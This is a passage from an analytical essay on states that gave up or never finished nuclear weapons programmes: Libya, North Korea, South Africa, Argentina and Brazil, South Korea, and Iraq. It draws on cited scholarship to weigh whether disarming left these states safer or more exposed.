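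Libya also declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent, 1,390 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons and 3,563 empty bombs. It destroyed the bombs within weeks but did not start destroying the mustard agent until October 2010. It had destroyed a little over half of the agent when the uprising began.

Libya got most of its nuclear equipment from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuges on the black market. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the part that can fuel a bomb. Khan's network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges of an old design and parts for 200 more, and Libya then ordered 10,000 of a better model. Parts for these began arriving in bulk in December 2002, but the rotors, which are the hardest parts to make, never came. These details are from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), the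 final report of the UN's nuclear inspectors. The inspectors accepted Libya's statement that it had never enriched uranium. Khan had also supplied bomb design documents, but the inspectors found no sign that anyone had worked from them, and concluded that Libya could not make the bomb components.

### Could Libya have had a bomb by 2011?

Several people estimated how long Libya still needed.

| Who made the estimate | Time needed from late 2003 | Weakness |
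|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | A warhead by 2007 | Later reviewers thought it overrated Libya's abilities |
| IAEA inspectors | Three to four years to start the enrichment plant | Covers the plant, not the bomb |
| Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the programme's head, Matuq Matuq | Five years to the threshold of a weapon | Both had reasons to make the programme look serious |
| Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA | Three to seven years to a weapon | He called it a gut feeling |

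Most of these estimates put a Libyan bomb before 2011, but they depend on the missing parts arriving and on Libya being able to run the plant. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, calls the five-year estimate clearly unrealistic. Libya had a small group of capable scientists but far too few staff. An expert it hired in the 1980s left after about ten years without producing a working centrifuge.

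Libya was also about to lose its supplier. American and British intelligence had penetrated Khan's network and seized a shipload of centrifuge parts in October 2003, before Libya agreed to anything. North Korea might have helped instead, since the US government concluded in 2005 that Libya's uranium gas had come from there. But whoever supplied the parts, Libya would still have had to assemble thousands of centrifuges, find people to run them, enrich the uranium and build the weapon. Braut-Hegghammer describes the programme as a series of initiatives that collapsed, largely because the Libyan state was so weak. Even if it had kept the programme, Libya probably would not have had a bomb when the uprising began.

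### Why Gaddafi agreed

US Vice President Dick Cheney credited the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan for Libya's decision to give up its programme, and noted that Gaddafi announced it days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, accept that American force had some influence but doubt that it mattered most. Libya had already offered to negotiate over its weapons in the 1990s, and it opened the decisive talks in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq.

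Pauly shows that threats alone could push Gaddafi away from disarming. After American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986, he began to speak of the bomb as a deterrent. He said in 1990 that nobody would think of attacking Libya if it had missiles that could reach New York. In 2001 President Bush sent word through Algeria's president that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Gaddafi did not get rid of them. Around that time, Libya paid Khan at least $100 million for the large centrifuge plant. Saddam's capture almost wrecked the deal, because Gaddafi feared that admitting to a weapons programme would provoke an American attack.

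Another explanation is sanctions. The United Nations had imposed them after Libyan agents blew up an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland in 1988, and lifted them in 2003 when Libya agreed to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion. American sanctions remained, and they hurt Libya's oil industry badly because American firms had supplied much of its equipment. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had been searching junkyards for parts. Gaddafi had also survived an attempted coup in 1993 and an Islamist insurgency, and needed money to keep his regime secure. In 1998 he sided with the officials who wanted foreign investment.

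Sanctions had been in force for years without producing a deal, however. Jentleson and Whytock argue that pressure succeeded only once the diplomacy met three conditions:

1. The demands were in proportion to the means, which ruled out demanding that the regime itself go.
2. Each concession earned a definite reward.
3. Libya believed that refusing would cost it something.

President Reagan's policy failed because he wanted Gaddafi gone. From 1999 American and British negotiators asked only for changes in Libya's behaviour, and the Libyans kept seeking reassurance that this was all they wanted. After centrifuge parts were seized, the negotiators privately showed Libya what they had found and kept it out of the press. Saif al-Islam later said that this discretion convinced his father they were not looking for an excuse to attack.

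This combined explanation fits the timing best. Gaddafi had lived with threats and sanctions since the 1980s, and he gave up the programme when he thought doing so would help him stay in power.

### What Libya received

The United States lifted most of its sanctions during 2004 and unfroze Libyan assets. It restored full diplomatic relations in 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The European Union ended its arms embargo, and in 2007 Libya won a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

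Libya got much less in the way of protection. Its negotiators asked for a security guarantee and did not get one. In a joint letter signed in June 2006, Britain and Libya each promised not to threaten or use force against the other. The United States made no such promise in writing.

Within a year, in December 2004, Gaddafi complained that the West had not really rewarded Libya for disarming, and said that North Korea and Iran had asked him what he had got in return. He still had a little leverage in late 2009, when Libya refused to let a Russian plane collect its last 5.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which sat in transport casks that could have leaked. Libya seems to have refused because Gaddafi was angry that he had not been allowed to pitch his tent outside the UN in New York, according to *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013). The plane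 took the uranium a month later.

### The uprising and the intervention

Protests against Gaddafi began in February 2011. His forces fired on the crowds, and the conflict soon became a civil war. At least 1,000 people had died before the foreign intervention, according to *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016). On 17 March, as Gaddafi's army closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. American, French and British forces began bombing two days later, and NATO then took over the campaign. It continued until rebels caught and killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

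Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's most serious worries in 2003 was that disarming would make it easier for Western powers to back a popular revolt.

The bargain of 2003, made under an earlier administration, hardly came up in Washington. Pauly compared the memoirs of people who attended the White House meetings and found no sign that any senior officials mentioned it. It entered the discussion only when President Obama asked the junior staff for their views.

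### Did disarmament cause Gaddafi's fall?

When North Korea drew that conclusion in March 2011, the US State Department replied that the bombing had "absolutely no connection" with Libya's disarmament (Hwang 2011, *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*). The reply agrees with the memoirs as a statement about motives, but it doesn't answer the more serious claim that the West would not have dared to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya.

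That claim is plausible. Nuclear threats are most believable when a government's survival is at stake, as Gaddafi's was, and the West had no vital interest in Libya. Obama's defence secretary, vice president, national security adviser and chief of staff all opposed intervening even though Libya had no bomb, so a small risk of nuclear retaliation might well have persuaded him not to intervene. The Asia Foundation (2011) quotes an unnamed South Korean who predicts that when North Korea collapses, its leaders will threaten to use their weapons to stay in power, and "even if they are bluffing, it's going to change the entire strategy".

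A Libyan bomb would have been hard to use as a deterrent. Libya's Scud-B missiles had a range of about 300 kilometres, too short to reach mainland Europe. Gaddafi could have threatened ships, neighbouring countries or his own rebellious cities, but using a bomb to stop the revolt would have destroyed what he wanted to rule. Defecting units might have taken the weapon with them, and fear of that could have drawn in foreign troops. Gaddafi still had about 11 tonnes of mustard agent in 2011, plus a stock he had hidden from inspectors, and it deterred nobody. This is only weak evidence about how much a bomb would have helped him, because he had few means of delivering the agent and it could not have done nearly as much damage as a nuclear weapon.

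A working bomb would probably have kept NATO out, and without NATO Gaddafi might have crushed the revolt. But when he gave up the programme in 2003, he had only a poor chance of having a bomb by 2011. He would have had to work towards one for years while the United States knew about the programme and had threatened to destroy it. A half-built enrichment plant in 2011 would have been one more target for NATO to bomb. Libya's fall still shows that assurances given in return for disarmament may not hold after a change of government or in a crisis over something else.

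### How North Korea got the bomb

North Korea stopped its programme for eight years, but it kept the means to restart. In 1994 the United States considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, which produced plutonium. The crisis ended that October with the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the reactor and the plant for extracting plutonium, and inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, a US-led group of countries would build it two reactors less suited to making weapons and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready.

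Neither side got everything it had bargained for. The new reactors fell years behind schedule, while North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The state news agency's *Detailed Report* (KCNA, 2003) blamed American hostility for the collapse. North Korea's complaints about delay had some basis, but so did the American accusation, since in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a working enrichment plant.

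North Korea could restart its programme quickly because about 8,000 spent fuel rods had stayed at Yongbyon throughout the freeze. It extracted their plutonium and tested its first bomb in October 2006, less than four years after the inspectors left. Libya would have needed much longer to restart because it had let the Americans fly its equipment to Tennessee.

By September 2017 North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests and fired missiles that could probably reach the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more.

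### What other governments learned from Libya

On 22 March 2011, three days into the bombing of Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's 2003 disarmament deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", as quoted in McDonald's *North Korea Suggests Libya Should Have Kept Nuclear Program* (2011). In a longer extract published in Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, the ministry accuses the United States of luring Libya with phrases such as "guarantee of security". Senior North Korean officials privately told the British ambassador that NATO would not have attacked if Gaddafi had not given up his nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Ex-envoy casts doubt on N. Korea nuke disarmament* (2011).

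Gaddafi had no nuclear weapons to give up, but the belief that disarming had left him vulnerable still spread. Because leaders act on what they believe, a case can make other governments less willing to disarm even if it is weak evidence that disarming is dangerous. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* recounts how Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his equipment like a child given a sweet. Saif al-Islam, who had argued for the deal, said in 2011 that its lesson was never to trust NATO.

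It is harder to say how far Libya changed anyone's policy. North Korea had tested two bombs before the uprising began. It had also drawn the same lesson earlier from Iraq, saying on an anniversary of the American invasion that disarming would only lead to another, according to OODA Loop's *N. Korea: Disarming Will Lead to Invasion*. Khamenei, despite his scorn, accepted limits on Iran's programme in 2015. Governments also have an interest in citing Libya, because it makes refusing to disarm sound prudent. Libya's example probably hardened positions that they already held and made them likely to demand more in any future bargain.

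Events in 2018 showed that the Libyan example no longer offered much reassurance. John Bolton had been a senior official in 2003, when British and American negotiators kept him out of the Libya talks because they feared he would wreck them. By April 2018 he was President Trump's national security adviser, and he said the administration had the "Libya model" in mind for North Korea. He meant the swift removal of the whole programme. Trump took the phrase to mean Gaddafi's overthrow, and warned that the same could happen if there was no deal.

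North Korea's vice foreign minister, Kim Kye Gwan, answered that it was absurd to compare a nuclear-armed state with Libya, which had been at the initial stage of development. He was right about this, and he contradicted what his colleagues had told the British ambassador. Trump called off his meeting with Kim Jong Un, then changed his mind, and the two met in Singapore in June.

### What the weapons have bought North Korea

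No state has attacked North Korea since its first nuclear test, but none attacked it in the 53 years between the end of the Korean War and that test either, even though it gave the United States cause. North Korea seized an American spy ship in 1968 and shot down an American aircraft in 1969, killing 31 people. President Nixon considered retaliating for the shootdown but decided against it.

Geography explains much of this restraint. Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean guns and rockets. In 1994 American commanders told President Clinton that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, according to the journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*. The research organisation RAND estimated in 2020 that North Korea had nearly 6,000 artillery systems within range of large South Korean cities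 and could kill many thousands of people in an hour without using nuclear or chemical weapons. A 1961 treaty also commits China to defend North Korea.

Nuclear weapons add to the deterrence North Korea gets from its artillery. Artillery threatens South Korea, whereas long-range missiles threaten American cities, and an American president might value the two differently. A nuclear arsenal would also make outsiders hesitate to intervene if the regime began to collapse, which is the situation closest to Libya's. Neither benefit has faced a real test. The arsenal has not ended threats against North Korea, which peaked in 2017, the year of the long-range missile tests, when Trump promised "fire and fury" and told the UN that the United States might have to destroy the country totally.

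The weapons have not freed North Korea from sanctions either. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions days after the 2006 test, and by the end of 2017 it had banned exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped imports of oil. In Hanoi in 2019, Kim offered to close Yongbyon if the main sanctions were lifted, and Trump refused. Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich note that North Korea has received far more aid than countries of similar size and wealth, so the programme has had some value in bargaining. However, North Korea received fuel oil in the 1990s in exchange for stopping the programme. More recently it has obtained money and a defence treaty from Russia by sending shells and soldiers for the war against Ukraine, which it could have done without nuclear weapons.

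The artillery probably mattered most before 2006, because the losses it could inflict deterred an attack on the unfinished programme. Libya had nothing comparable. Its army could not protect even the capital from American aircraft, and no great power had promised to defend the country. If Gaddafi had tried to follow North Korea's example, he would have had no such protection while his programme was unfinished.

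## South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea: restraint without attack

Ukraine and Libya dominate the debate because foreign forces later attacked both. South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea also gave up nuclear weapons or the means of making them, but no foreign army has invaded any of them since, which is partly why people cite them less often. These four cases may also deserve less weight if the danger to each country had mostly passed by the time it made its choice.

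### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa decided to build nuclear weapons as it lost its buffer states and foreign support. In 1974 a coup in Portugal led to the end of colonial rule in Angola and Mozambique, and from 1975 Cuban troops built up in Angola with Soviet support. The United States secretly backed South Africa's intervention there until Congress stopped the aid in 1976. In August 1977 the Soviet Union spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert and alerted Washington, which warned South Africa not to test a weapon. The UN imposed an arms embargo that November. The following year the government formally decided to build a small arsenal.

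By 1989 it had six bombs and was working on a seventh. It planned to use them in three stages, as van Wyk and Möser explain in *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (2019), a study based on archives and interviews:

1. Neither confirm nor deny that the bombs existed.
2. If an enemy threatened South African territory, tell the United States and other countries about them in secret.
3. If that brought no help, announce them publicly and perhaps test one.

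The plan did not go as far as dropping a bomb on anyone, because the government feared retaliation. Its leaders hoped Western governments would intervene to defuse the crisis, so they were trying to pressure a possible protector as much as an enemy.

South Africa came closest to carrying out the plan in 1988, when about 12,000 of Cuba's best troops took up positions in southern Angola, near the border with Namibia, which South Africa then ruled. South Africa called up its 140,000 reservists. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 5 August. In September and October, after its own troops had left Angola, South Africa built a shed over one of its old test shafts and reopened the shaft. Pabian, an analyst at an American weapons laboratory, pointed out in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995) that these dates don't fit the South African scholar Renfrew Christie's conclusion that the threat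 of a test had driven the Cubans out of Angola. Pabian thinks the shed was a precaution in case the peace failed. He adds that it would have given American officials, if they noticed it, one more reason to make the ceasefire hold.

There is therefore little evidence that the arsenal protected South Africa. The writer of a secret foreign ministry memorandum of September 1988, which van Wyk and Möser found in the archives, made much the same case. The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting apartheid, was still attacking, boycotts and sanctions continued, and the nuclear policy had deepened the country's isolation. The writer could see no good target for a bomb in such a thinly populated region, and feared that confirming the arsenal might provoke the superpowers into attacking first. If that fear was justified, the second half of the plan would have created the danger it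 was meant to remove.

### Why South Africa dismantled them

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, ordered an end to the nuclear weapons programme in November, and gave the final order to dismantle the bombs in February 1990. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 but said nothing about having had bombs. De Klerk disclosed them to a joint session of parliament on 24 March 1993, after other countries had accused South Africa of hiding enriched uranium. That September, IAEA inspectors concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared was consistent with what its pilot plant could have produced.

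De Klerk's explanation begins with the reduced threat to South Africa. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement that gave Namibia independence and sent 50,000 Cuban troops home. The Cold War ended soon afterwards. He told parliament that in these circumstances a nuclear deterrent was "superfluous" and had become an obstacle to better relations with other countries.

Ending that isolation was itself a reason to disarm. The foreign minister, Pik Botha, had advised de Klerk to release Nelson Mandela and give up the bombs if he wanted to improve South Africa's standing. Giving up the bombs alone would have helped much less, because many of the sanctions were a response to apartheid. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, said that joining the treaty would have brought no tangible benefit without political reform. Pauly describes this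 problem of overlapping sanctions. Once de Klerk had decided on reform, disarming could bring benefits, and the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions after South Africa joined the treaty.

De Klerk was also about to negotiate with the ANC, which would inherit any remaining weapons if it won power, as it did in 1994. Niel Barnard, his intelligence chief, later said he had worried about the bombs reaching the ANC, partly because Mandela was close to Gaddafi. De Klerk never gave this as a reason for dismantling them. Stumpf, who helped to dismantle the weapons, did not think de Klerk feared that the ANC would misuse them. Stumpf thought that keeping the bombs would have further complicated an already difficult transfer of power from a white minority to a black majority.

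For *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001), the political scientist Peter Liberman interviewed dozens of South African nuclear policymakers. He found partial support for three explanations: security, the interests of the organisations that ran the programme, and economic incentives combined with sensitivity to foreign pressure. The timing of the main decisions fits the security explanation. But he calls the original threat remote and says nuclear deterrence was of limited use against it, so security only weakly explains why South Africa armed. The state arms company had lost interest in the bombs by 1989, though politicians made the decisions. So much changed in about eighteen months that nobody can cleanly separate the causes.

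South Africa gave up its nuclear arsenal but kept some latent capability. De Klerk's government destroyed the blueprints but kept the uranium from the bombs and much of its enrichment technology. He was therefore exaggerating when he said, as quoted in the Roanoke Times' *S. Africa Once Had 6 A-Bombs* (1993), that South Africa would "never be able to build a nuclear device again".

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

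South Africa disarmed alone and in secret, whereas Argentina and Brazil acted together, stopping short of building a bomb and letting each other monitor their nuclear programs. Both had secretly developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection, and neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil's armed forces had also dug shafts for a nuclear test at Serra do Cachimbo, a base in the Amazon.

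Relations between Argentina and Brazil had begun to improve before the two governments addressed the nuclear question. In 1979 they settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River. Brazil quietly helped Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982, and civilian presidents replaced military rulers in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. But suspicion remained. In 1985 Brazilian newspapers reported that the army minister favoured developing a bomb, and that October a Brazilian air force plane flew twice over Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. When Argentina proposed mutual inspections a month later, Brazil agreed only to a working group. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* is the source for these episodes and most of the steps below.

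| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1985 | Presidents Alfonsín of Argentina and Sarney of Brazil set up a joint working group. |
| July 1987 | Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu at Alfonsín's invitation. |
| September 1987 | Brazil tells Argentina that it can enrich uranium before it tells the world. |
| April 1988 | Alfonsín visits Brazil's enrichment plant at Aramar. The working group becomes a permanent committee that meets every 120 days. |
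| November 1988 | The two sides visit Argentina's plutonium-separation facilities at Ezeiza. |
| September 1990 | Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, seals a shaft at Cachimbo and renounces even "peaceful" nuclear explosions. |
| November 1990 | Collor and Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, agree on a common system of accounting for nuclear material. |
| July 1991 | A treaty bans nuclear explosives in both countries and creates a joint inspection agency, ABACC. |
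| December 1991 | The two countries and ABACC sign an inspection agreement with the IAEA. |

ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, sends experts from each country to inspect the other's nuclear sites. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) reports that it carried out 114 inspections in 2020 on a budget of about $5 million a year, which the two countries share equally. Most of its inspectors have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, so they understand the facilities they inspect. They also have a motive to catch a neighbour that cheats, as Nuclear Engineering International notes.

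Argentina and Brazil originally planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants directly. Negotiators then realised that if one country's officials reported something odd at the other's plant, the report itself could start a conflict, so they put an independent agency between the two, as Bandarra recounts in *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025). The title comes from a Brazilian safeguards expert, who compared the agency to cotton wool packed between two crystals.

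Mutual inspection removed much of the risk for Argentina and Brazil in forgoing nuclear weapons. If either had stopped alone, the other might have built a bomb without its knowledge. With inspectors in place, each could expect some warning, so it had less need to build a bomb as a precaution and less reason to attack the other's plants. Both kept their enrichment technology, so a country that cheated could not count on staying ahead for long. But no serious crisis has tested the arrangement, so nobody knows whether it would prevent the race to rearm that Waltz feared.

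Argentina and Brazil also wanted to reassure other countries. American and European governments were suspicious of both programmes, and Alfonsín hoped inspections would satisfy them without Argentina having to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both countries considered the treaty unfair, but they joined it later in the 1990s.

Other countries might find the arrangement between Argentina and Brazil hard to copy. Dunlap describes the two as "rivals rather than mortal enemies". Two ABACC directors told him that the arrangement had required compatible technical systems, political and military trust, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. He doubts that it would suit two countries when only one has nuclear weapons, as with the two Koreas.

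### South Korea and its protector

South Korea had an enemy across the border and depended on an ally it did not fully trust. The United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there in 1971. President Park Chung-hee reportedly told his scientists to build nuclear bombs by 1977, according to a secret American report described in the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017). His government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent fuel. In June 1975, weeks after the fall of South Vietnam, Park told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to start developing its own weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella, as *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* recounts.

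American officials expected a South Korean bomb to make the region more dangerous. In a 1975 memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Lodal and Elliott warned that North Korea would press its allies for the same capability, and that China and the Soviet Union might feel threatened. In another version of the memorandum, they recommended telling Seoul that it could lose American nuclear assistance over the plant, and proposed a share in a future regional plant as an inducement.

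The officials' draft threats mainly concerned money and technology. One memorandum released by the National Security Archive proposed warning Seoul that if it went ahead, Washington would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for a nuclear power station. Canada and France helped apply pressure, and South Korea gave up the French plant in early 1976. The threat to military protection was vaguer. According to Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas*, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told his South Korean counterpart in May 1976 that Washington would review the whole relationship if Seoul insisted on nuclear weapons. Rumsfeld had little need to be more specific, because American troops were still stationed between Seoul and the North.

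The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy has built a theory around this kind of pressure. In his chapter of *Project on Nuclear Issues* (Anderson, Bloyer and colleagues, 2012), he argues that a protector can threaten to withdraw anything it provides, from troops and arms to economic aid. The threat works best when the ally depends heavily on the protector and the protector could leave without much harm to itself. Gerzhoy thinks a promise of nuclear protection is not enough on its own to stop an ally from seeking a bomb, because the ally can never be sure the protector will honour the promise. But the promise does make coercion easier, since an ally that gives in will not be defenceless.

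Gerzhoy's detailed evidence in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* comes from West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969. He concludes that a protector may need to threaten an ally with abandonment as well as reassure it. As Miller noted in *Article Review 50* (2016), this departs from the usual view that alliances prevent proliferation by making allies feel safe. The South Korean record fits Gerzhoy's theory fairly well, though the best-documented threats concerned reactors and loans rather than abandonment. South Africa did not depend on the United States in this way. When American law cut off fuel for its power reactors in 1978, South Africa built its own plants to make the fuel, and Washington lost what leverage it had.

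Restraint under a protector therefore replaces one risk with another. South Korea became less likely to provoke its neighbours, but it still depended on decisions made in Washington. In 1977, although Park had given up the French plant, President Carter announced that he would withdraw all American ground troops. He shelved the plan only in 1979. In 2019 the Trump administration asked South Korea to pay about $5 billion a year for the troops, roughly five times what it was paying. Seoul held out and settled in 2021 for an increase of about 14 percent. A protector's demands are usually milder than an enemy's, and its leverage is limited when it also wants to stay, but unlike an enemy it can hurt the state by leaving.

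South Koreans have again debated building a bomb as North Korea's arsenal has grown. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) reports that nearly 77 percent of South Koreans in an early 2023 survey thought their country needed its own nuclear weapons programme, and that the president raised the issue too. That April the United States offered South Korea a bigger say in nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. In November 2025 the United States also agreed to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, though fifty years earlier it had fought to keep reprocessing out of the country. These technologies would shorten the time South Korea needed to build a bomb and give it some leverage over the United States.

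### Had the threat already faded?

A sceptic can reply that states give up weapons when they already feel safe, so their safety afterwards proves nothing. Statistical studies of coercion face the same problem.

South Africa fits this objection closely. In 1981 its foreign ministry told the United States, in a statement Pabian quotes, that it could not sign the treaty and so "set the minds of its would-be attackers at rest" while the country was under threat. South Africa acted accordingly, preparing a test shaft while the peace was uncertain and dismantling its bombs only after the Cubans had agreed to leave. Its later safety is therefore almost no evidence of what would have happened if it had disarmed in 1981. But Gerzhoy fairly points out that a state whose enemies are fading could still keep its weapons in case they return, so something else must persuade it to give them up. De Klerk's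 reason was probably that he wanted to end his country's isolation and hand over power without the extra trouble of an arsenal.

The objection is only partly right about Argentina and Brazil. The worst of their rivalry was over by 1982, and neither was preparing to attack the other. But the reports about the army minister and the flights over Pilcaniyeu came later, while both enrichment programmes were advancing. The presidents' visits began while there was still reason for fear, and they seem to have helped reduce it. The case is good evidence that inspection can stop a moderate rivalry from becoming an arms race, but much weaker evidence about restraint towards a rival bent on conquest.

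South Korea does not fit the objection. North Korea remained hostile and has killed South Koreans since. Its agents bombed a visiting South Korean delegation in Burma in 1983. In 2010 an international investigation blamed it for sinking a South Korean warship, which killed 46 sailors, and it shelled a South Korean island later that year. A South Korean bomb might not have prevented any of this, since nuclear-armed states have suffered limited attacks too. The North has not invaded, but American troops have been in the South throughout. South Korea therefore shows that a state under serious threat can go without nuclear weapons if a strong ally stays, but none of the four states faced such a threat alone.

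## Iraq and Iran: attacked without having the weapon

Iraq and Iran had no protector like South Korea's, and both ran nuclear programmes for years without producing a weapon. Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, as Fuhrmann notes, but Israel and the United States have each bombed nuclear sites in both countries, and the United States also invaded Iraq. By 2003 Iraq had given up its banned weapons but could not prove it. Iran kept the means to make a bomb but did not make one.

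### The strike on Osirak

In the 1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have produced plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and sold it a research reactor, known as Osirak, that was much less suited to producing plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, nevertheless called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores in France in 1979, and Iran bombed the site in 1980. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had started up. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that every future Israeli leader would do the same in similar circumstances.

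The reactor was probably years away from supplying a bomb. Political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made if Iraq had evaded inspection. Even the most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kilograms, so the times below are minimums.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 5 kg |
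|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | About 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | Not given | 10 to 30 years for one warhead |

Iraq would have had trouble evading inspection. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France could have cut off the fuel as soon as anyone noticed.

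The raid made Saddam more determined to build a bomb. He freed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had jailed in 1979, and told him to build one in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while it enriched uranium at sites they were not inspecting. According to Pauly, Israeli intelligence did not learn of this work until 1989.

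Scholars disagree about whether the raid started Iraq's weapons programme or only accelerated it. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the raid triggered a covert programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. Reiter and Pauly date Saddam's first orders for a weapons programme to 1979, two years before the raid. The raid's defenders point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Reiter replies that inspections would have kept Saddam from getting Osirak's plutonium anyway, and that Iraqi scientists had not yet solved the problems of designing a weapon.

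The raid therefore probably delayed the programme by less than its defenders think, and it left the outside world unable to observe it. Iraq might well have had a bomb in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The war that followed led to the bombing of his nuclear plants and brought in inspectors with much greater powers.

### Iraq disarms and cannot prove it

Under the terms that ended the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Saddam admitted to what the inspectors already knew about and secretly destroyed most of the rest. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team under the former UN inspector Charles Duelfer searched the country and questioned its leaders. In the chapter *Regime Strategic Intent* of its 2004 report, usually called the Duelfer report, the team concluded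 that Iraq's capability to make such weapons was essentially destroyed in 1991.

Because Iraq had destroyed weapons without witnesses, it had little evidence to offer when inspectors asked where they had gone. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to the UN. Iraqi officials did not know how much he would reveal, so they packed documents into crates, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. In 2004 the CIA judged that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time, Western analysts took it as proof that Iraq confessed only when caught. Iraq also admitted hiding missiles, which it said it had destroyed in 1991, but the UN could not verify this and made its inspections more intrusive.

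Saddam may have wanted Iran to think he still had weapons of mass destruction. Duelfer's inspectors found that he had been deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Until late 2002, many senior Iraqi officers did not know whether the country had such weapons. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and that fear of his arsenal had kept American forces from marching on Baghdad in 1991. But the ambiguity that might deter Iran also gave the United States a reason to attack. According to the Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD*, he eventually realised that he had to convince Western governments that the weapons were gone.

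Pauly studied recordings of Saddam's meetings and found no new evidence that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. Pauly thinks Iraqi officials kept quiet because they feared each confession would bring more punishment. Before he defected, Kamil advised Saddam not to admit that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons, and to find another way of accounting for 17 tons of material it had already destroyed. In 1998 Saddam told his advisers that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw".

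Pauly's explanation is better supported because it rests on recordings made at the time, while Duelfer's team relied heavily on prisoners who feared prosecution. It also explains why Iraq made new admissions whenever it thought the inspectors already knew something. But the two motives are compatible, since a leader who was afraid to confess may also have seen some benefit in keeping Iran unsure about Iraq's weapons.

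The United States gave Saddam little reason to confess. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. In October 1998 Congress made removing him American policy. He had already told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and that year he stopped cooperating with the inspectors. They left in December, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days.

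Saddam let inspectors back in after a UN resolution in November 2002. Hans Blix, who led them, recalled that the Iraqis made an almost frantic effort to find evidence for him. The United States still invaded in March 2003. President George W. Bush had given Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, but had said in private that American troops would go in even if he left.

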